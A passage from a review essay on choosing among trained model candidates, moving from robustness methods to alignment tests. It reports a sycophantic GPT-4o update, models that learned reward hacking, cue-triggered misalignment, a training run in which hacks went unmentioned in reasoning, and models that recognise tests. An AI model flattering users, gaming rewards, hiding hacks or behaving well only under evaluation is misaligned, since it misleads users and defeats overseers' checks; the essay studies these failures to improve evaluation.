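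Consensus also fails if most candidates make the same mistake, just as an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. Suppose nine candidates for Colored MNIST follow colour and one follows shape. In the test domain with reversed colours, the colour models agree with each other on every digit, and the shape model agrees with them on only 30%. Selecting by consensus therefore picks a colour model, with 10% accuracy, over the shape model, with 75%. Fine-tuned candidates that share a pretrained model and a dataset are likely to share errors too, so this is a serious weakness for alignment.

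*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) argues that label-free methods assume a link between their signal and accuracy. It favours active model selection, in which a few chosen examples from the new distribution are labelled. A few labels would expose the problem in the Colored MNIST example, because the colour models would get nine out of ten examples wrong.

### Uncertainty during training

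*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting a checkpoint from training records, which requires neither shifted data nor a validation set. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and the training program already records each answer's reward and probability. To score a checkpoint, the method takes the questions from the preceding 100 steps, keeps the few per cent on which the model was least certain, and calculates the average reward on those. It then selects the checkpoint with the highest average. This adds almost no computation to training.

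The rule isn't fully label-free, because somebody has to supply the rewards. It assumes that a model that does well on the hardest familiar questions will also do well on unfamiliar ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on three models with at most about a billion parameters, using three training sets of mathematics questions and four benchmarks. The rule was best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 combinations. However, they chose how many hard questions to keep by accuracy on one of the benchmarks, which gives the rule an unfair advantage there. On the other three, going by their reported averages, the rule beat ordinary validation reward in 21 of 27 cases and the last checkpoint in 16, with two ties. These comparisons aren't independent, since the same checkpoints appear in several of them. The smallest benchmark has only 50 problems, so one more correct answer adds two points.

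The advantage over validation therefore looks real for these small models, but the advantage over keeping the last checkpoint is less clear. The benchmarks were harder than much of the training data, but they still consisted of math problems with checkable answers. In preference training, the reward comes from a learned model that is least reliable on unusual responses. If uncertain responses are also unusual, the rule would give the most weight to the least reliable rewards.

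### Averaging weights instead of choosing

A developer who can't tell which run is best can combine them. A model soup averages the parameters of several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, which makes a single model that costs no more to run than any of them. A related method mixes a fine-tuned model, with parameters θ₁, with the model it started from, θ₀:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

At α = 0 this is the starting model, and at α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging predictions, except in a linear model. It works only if the points between the models also have low loss, which may not be true of copies that have learned different rules. For example, a blend of two BERT models from separate basins of the loss could be worse than either.

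*AutoFT* reports that averaging an ordinary fine-tuned CLIP model with the original raised ID accuracy on ImageNet from 81.4% to 82.5% and average OOD accuracy from 54.8% to 61.3%. The gain is much larger than any selection rule in this section has produced on natural images, and it required no shifted data. The same procedure changed nothing on the wildlife photographs. The original CLIP model scored only 8.7 there, so mixing it in could add little, and α was chosen by ID accuracy.

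Soups gave smaller improvements. On the wildlife photographs, an average drawn from more than 70 fine-tuned models scored 43.3 under shift, compared with 41.4 for an ordinary model of the same architecture. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region rose from 46.1% to 47.6%. ID performance also improved in both cases. But training 70 models takes a lot of extra compute unless the developer has already trained them for a hyperparameter search.

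*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) combines averaging with a training penalty that limits how far fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original brought further gains both in and out of distribution, which suggests that the two methods help in somewhat different ways.

Averaging models still requires selection, because someone has to choose which models to mix and in what proportion. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tried nine values of the mixing weight α for a language model and compared them by validation loss. It used 600 validation examples generated with GPT-4 to resemble the chat benchmark MT-Bench, so its choice of α favoured one known target. If α is chosen by a score that doesn't reflect safety, the resulting mixture may be less safe than it would be with another α.

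For safety, the starting model matters most. If it is a well-behaved chat model, moving back towards it should restore some of the behaviour that fine-tuning damaged. Kim and colleagues' similar method, which blends earlier parameters into each update, helped far more with plain requests than with jailbreaks. If the starting model already has the fault, mixing can't repair it. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, has a similar limit. It takes less compute to run than an ensemble, but an error that every model makes will probably survive the averaging.

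### Looking inside the candidates

The signals so far all come from models' outputs or the training process. Inspecting a model's internals might reveal which rule it has learned before it receives any shifted inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small Transformers trained to decide whether a string of brackets was valid.

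Two rules fit the training data. One accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other also requires correct nesting, so that each opening bracket comes before its closing bracket. Both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "))((". Strings like "))((" were absent from the training data and served as the OOD test. All the models reached at least 99% ID accuracy, but on the new strings some applied the counting rule, some applied the nesting rule, and others behaved somewhere between the two or used a cruder shortcut.

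Li and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that control how much one position in a text draws on the others. In some models, a head's attention distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those that had such a head on in-distribution data rejected most of the badly nested strings. The head's absence was less informative, because about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings lacked one.

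They then fitted predictors of which models would follow the nesting rule and tested them on models left out of the fitting. The table gives AUROC. For the last column, the fitting also excluded every model with the same depth and weight decay as the tested model.

| Predictor | Familiar settings | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
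| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a developer has already tested many models with the same hyperparameters as a candidate on shifted data, those hyperparameters are more informative than the candidate's internals. The internals still help when the hyperparameters are new and therefore almost useless for prediction, and when candidates differ only in seed. In a second experiment, 79 language models with identical hyperparameters learned to turn English statements into questions, and a similar attention head predicted their OOD behaviour with an AUROC of 0.76. Given one model with each behaviour, a developer using this signal would correctly identify which was which about three times in four.

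An attention head's pattern can predict a behaviour without causing it. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention of the bracket models, models with one type of head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but models with another type got better, so the second type had been interfering with the rule it predicted. A developer can use such a head to choose between models, but training a model to have more of them might make it worse.

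The bracket task is much simpler than alignment. Li and colleagues knew both possible rules in advance and could measure the OOD behaviour of hundreds of models, whereas developers of a large language model rarely know which shortcuts it might have learned. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more modest use of internal signals, in which researchers predict where a particular model will fail and then write harder tests for it. If a prediction is wrong, they have only wasted a test.

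The closest attempt to apply this to alignment looks at how the weights change. Fierro and Roger (2025), whose work Schreiber and Goldstein summarise, compare a checkpoint's weight update with a direction associated with misalignment. If Δ is the difference between the checkpoint's parameters and the starting model's, and v is the misalignment direction, the signal is their cosine similarity

cos(Δ, v) = Δ·v / ( |Δ| · |v| )

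It is 1 if the update points exactly along v and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Fierro and Roger found that it can detect emergent misalignment during training without testing the model's behaviour. A developer could therefore calculate it at every checkpoint with very little compute and stop training when it starts to rise. The developer first has to find v, for instance by training one copy of the model to behave badly and another to behave well, then comparing their weights.

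The method has so far been tested only on models with 7 billion parameters. Insecure code caused consistent misalignment only in much larger models, where the method would be most useful. The method also assumes that the fault lies along a direction the developer already has, so a direction found from one kind of decline could miss another, such as a loss of truthfulness.

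## Selecting on alignment tests: what it gains and how it can mislead

Patterns in models' weights and agreement between models are both indirect evidence of alignment. A developer could instead test each candidate for the behaviour that matters, such as honesty or not cheating on tasks, and keep the one that does best. Developers already run such tests before release. For example, the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which describes the model's safety testing, was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. But a developer can use these tests to inform a release without using them to choose between candidates.

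### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

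OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to give the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and launched the update.

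Training made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But selection failed too, because OpenAI already had a better candidate, the version it later restored. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the sycophancy because its metrics included the same thumbs ratings that the new reward used. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their responses to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, such a model does well in both training and selection.

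The model misbehaved with ordinary users on ordinary prompts, so this was mostly not a case of brittle alignment. Catching the misbehavior wouldn't have required shifted data. A sycophancy test on familiar prompts might have been enough, which is a good argument for testing alignment directly.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That seems right in hindsight, but one case isn't enough to tell how reliable the testers' unease is. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about the other updates. If testers object to half of all good updates, always deferring to them would block many improvements.

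OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it selects models. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try models early. It said it would refine its training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy.

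OpenAI could only say that each change may have played a part. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and it could make such diagnoses more precise. But a new sycophancy test will not detect other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour elsewhere

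An alignment test can also measure the right thing on too narrow a set of inputs. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline also became misaligned more broadly. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. The researchers then gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic ones, where a model carries out tasks with tools.

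The chat evaluation was in effect an in-distribution validation set for the safety training. It would have ranked the models correctly, since the safety-trained model was better in chat and, on these figures, no worse on agentic tasks. But it greatly overestimated how much the training had achieved. A developer who used the chat score to decide whether the model was safe as an agent would have made a serious mistake.

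Dubiński and colleagues show that the gap between results on a standard test and a slightly different one can be even wider. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of good and bad examples, then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They also asked versions of the questions that contained a cue from the bad training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

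| Model and training data | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest harmless chat | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, the rest safe recipes without fish | "Fishing trip" instead of "road trip" in one question | 0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for legitimate purposes | Say that the answer is for a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |
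| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chat examples | Format the answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41 |

With the cue, the models' misbehaviour went well beyond the bad examples, and included harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to code or fish. Truthfulness tests didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained on fish recipes did as well on TruthfulQA as the original GPT-4o.

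The standard questions would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing how much insecure code to tolerate. GPT-4o's score on them stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, while its score with the cue rose to 25.0%. The last row is more encouraging because training on harmless chat after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, left very little misalignment even with the cue.

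Models that pass the same alignment test can also behave very differently from seed to seed. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. They used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Nine copies suppressed the persona when tested without a system prompt. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of these nine never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. Like a validation score, the alignment test therefore did not determine how a model would behave under other conditions.

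In the Anthropic study, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and the company has started using it to train Claude. The study's evaluations did not include the training instruction, so they may have missed misalignment that the instruction would bring out. Dubiński and colleagues give several reasons why the method may work better at Anthropic than in their own experiments. Anthropic's models learned from their own responses, and in a similar test this reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment under the training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Anthropic also trained on written reasoning, which helped in another test.

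These failures complicate the advice to test models on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the misalignment appeared on prompts that resembled the bad part of the training data, while the standard questions, which looked nothing like that data, revealed none. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess the right cues without knowing which data were bad. But developers usually have their own training data, and could write alignment questions in the format of each source. These questions wouldn't find every trigger, since even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought out the Hitler persona in some models.

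### Selecting on a detector and training against it

Developers could use a good alignment test to choose between finished models, or they could add it to the training objective. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) argues that choosing between finished models is much safer. Its example is someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. They could probably find one by stopping strangers and asking them to translate a phrase, but a poster announcing the phrase and the prize would not work, because anyone could look up the translation.

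Let a be the share of training runs that produce an aligned model, s the share of aligned models that pass the test, and q the share of misaligned models that pass. If a developer trains models independently and keeps the first one that passes, the probability that it is aligned is

P(aligned | pass) = a·s / ( a·s + (1 − a)·q )

Suppose 10% of runs produce an aligned model, and 95% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones pass the test. Out of 1,000 runs, 95 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 180 of the 900 misaligned ones. About 35% of the passing models are therefore aligned, up from 10% without the test. The developer needs about 3.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

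Now suppose the developer trains against the test, and this teaches every misaligned model to pass without making any of them aligned. Then 995 of the 1,000 models pass, and the aligned share among them is back to about 10%, so the test has become useless for selecting aligned models.

The post's own example uses a more accurate test, which correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones, so selection raises the aligned share from 10% to 50%. The post also concedes that selection can't do much if alignment is rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

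The case against training on the test assumes that training changes only whether misaligned models pass. One commenter on the post objected that training also changes how many models are aligned, and that developers should weigh the two effects. With the invented rates, training against the test beats selection if it raises the share of aligned models above about 36%, even if every misaligned model then passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, and that some are more useful in training while others are better held in reserve. This seems right, but a developer who trains on the only good test can no longer use it to check whether the resulting model is aligned.

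### Google's accidental penalty

Training pressure can accidentally reach a signal that developers use for detection, as happened in a small training run at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

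Suppose that the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 were mentioned in the model's reasoning and 11 were not. By the end there were 126, with 80 mentioned and 46 not. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a drop of about 10% and might have kept the final checkpoint as the best behaved, even though the model hacked more than at the start.

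Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training weakened the detector less than in the invented example, where it made every misaligned model pass. Someone reading the reasoning at the end of the run could still have caught about 64% of the hacks, though longer training might have hidden more. The result supports the claim that training against a detector weakens it, but it doesn't show whether selecting on the detector would have been safer. Testing that would take a third run, in which developers used the reasoning only to choose between checkpoints.

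### How repeated selection wears out a test

Developers look at which recipes did well, change the next run accordingly and usually try for the highest score, rather than drawing models at random until one passes. The detector post acknowledges this, but argues that overfitting to a validation set is in practice much less of a problem than overfitting to a training objective. That is plausible for ordinary benchmarks, since even deliberate tuning on test data left the top-ranked model unchanged on five of them.

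Alignment tests may lose their value faster, because a change that hides a fault can raise the score as much as one that removes it. Suppose a developer keeps adopting changes that help models pass, and these changes let a larger share of misaligned models pass without making more models aligned. If the other hypothetical rates stay the same, the test loses most of its value well before every model passes.

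| Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|
| 20% | 35% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 100% | 10% |

Mixing harmless chat into the insecure-code training data made GPT-4o pass the standard questions, but the model still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained a cue. A developer who tried several remedies and kept the first one that passed could easily have chosen this one, even without training on the test.

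Repeated attempts are also less useful if they tend to succeed or fail together. Another commenter on the detector post expects this because alignment may turn out to be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, it has a 35% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has only a 3% chance, because the first would have been very unlikely to fail if the ideas worked. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

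The post's author replied that some ideas will probably fail even if alignment is easy, so testing would still help. The truth is presumably between full independence and the extreme case. Either way, developers should record how many candidates failed before one passed, because a pass after ten failures is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes checks for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* considers whether deception or contaminated evaluation data could have distorted its conclusions.

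Suppose that half of all misaligned models recognise the test and always pass, while the other half pass 20% of the time. Then 60% of misaligned models pass, and only 15% of passing models are aligned. Selection also raises the share of misaligned models that recognise the test from half to five sixths, because the developer discards most of those that don't. This happens even if nobody has trained the models to hide anything.

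A second test of the same kind adds little if the models that recognise the first test also recognise the second. In that case, the share of passing models that are aligned rises only from 15% to 16%. If no models recognised the tests and the tests' errors were independent, it would rise from 35% to 71%. Adding more tests therefore helps much less than using tests that fail for different reasons, just as a reward model ensemble helps more when its members fail for different reasons.

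Models have a harder time recognising that they are being tested when the evidence comes from real use. OpenAI's planned trial phase with volunteers could provide such evidence if someone looks for misbehaviour and doesn't just count the users who approve. The trial can't replace testing for rare and serious harms, because it may not reveal a problem until someone has been harmed.

### Tests held in reserve and outside evaluators

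When repeated use has made a test unreliable, the usual solution is to reserve another for the final check, as developers do with an ordinary test set. But if a model fails the reserved test and they adjust the training recipe until one passes, that test has become part of the selection and they need a new one.

A reserved test is useful only if it catches misaligned models that passed the test used for selection. Developers could measure this by training a copy of the model against one test and checking how well the other still detects the remaining misbehaviour. If both tests get worse at detecting it, the reserved test is a poor final check.

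They also need to know how often a test misses faults. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends heavily on whether the test catches 60% or 99% of faults. With the invented rates for aligned models, 21% of passing models would be aligned in the first case and 91% in the second. The paper proposes fine-tuning models to have known faults, such as sycophancy, and counting how many the test catches. Faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so this estimate of the catch rate is probably too high, though it is still better than having none.

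Outside evaluators can keep their tests out of the developer's reach. Gray Swan, a security company, writes its own safety benchmarks and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 25 scenarios and 20 models. One of them, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. But Gray Swan tests models as they are released, too late to affect which candidate the developer chose. Evaluators working inside a company could test candidates earlier, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards such embedded evaluations.

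How much an outside evaluator tells the developer also matters. Suppose the evaluator reports only whether a candidate passed, and the developer stops at the first pass. Before each new attempt, the developer knows only that all earlier candidates failed, which gives little guidance on how to get round the test. If each misaligned candidate has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five such candidates passes is at most 10%. A detailed report on every failure would help the developer fix real faults, but it would also make it easier to produce a model that passes without being aligned.
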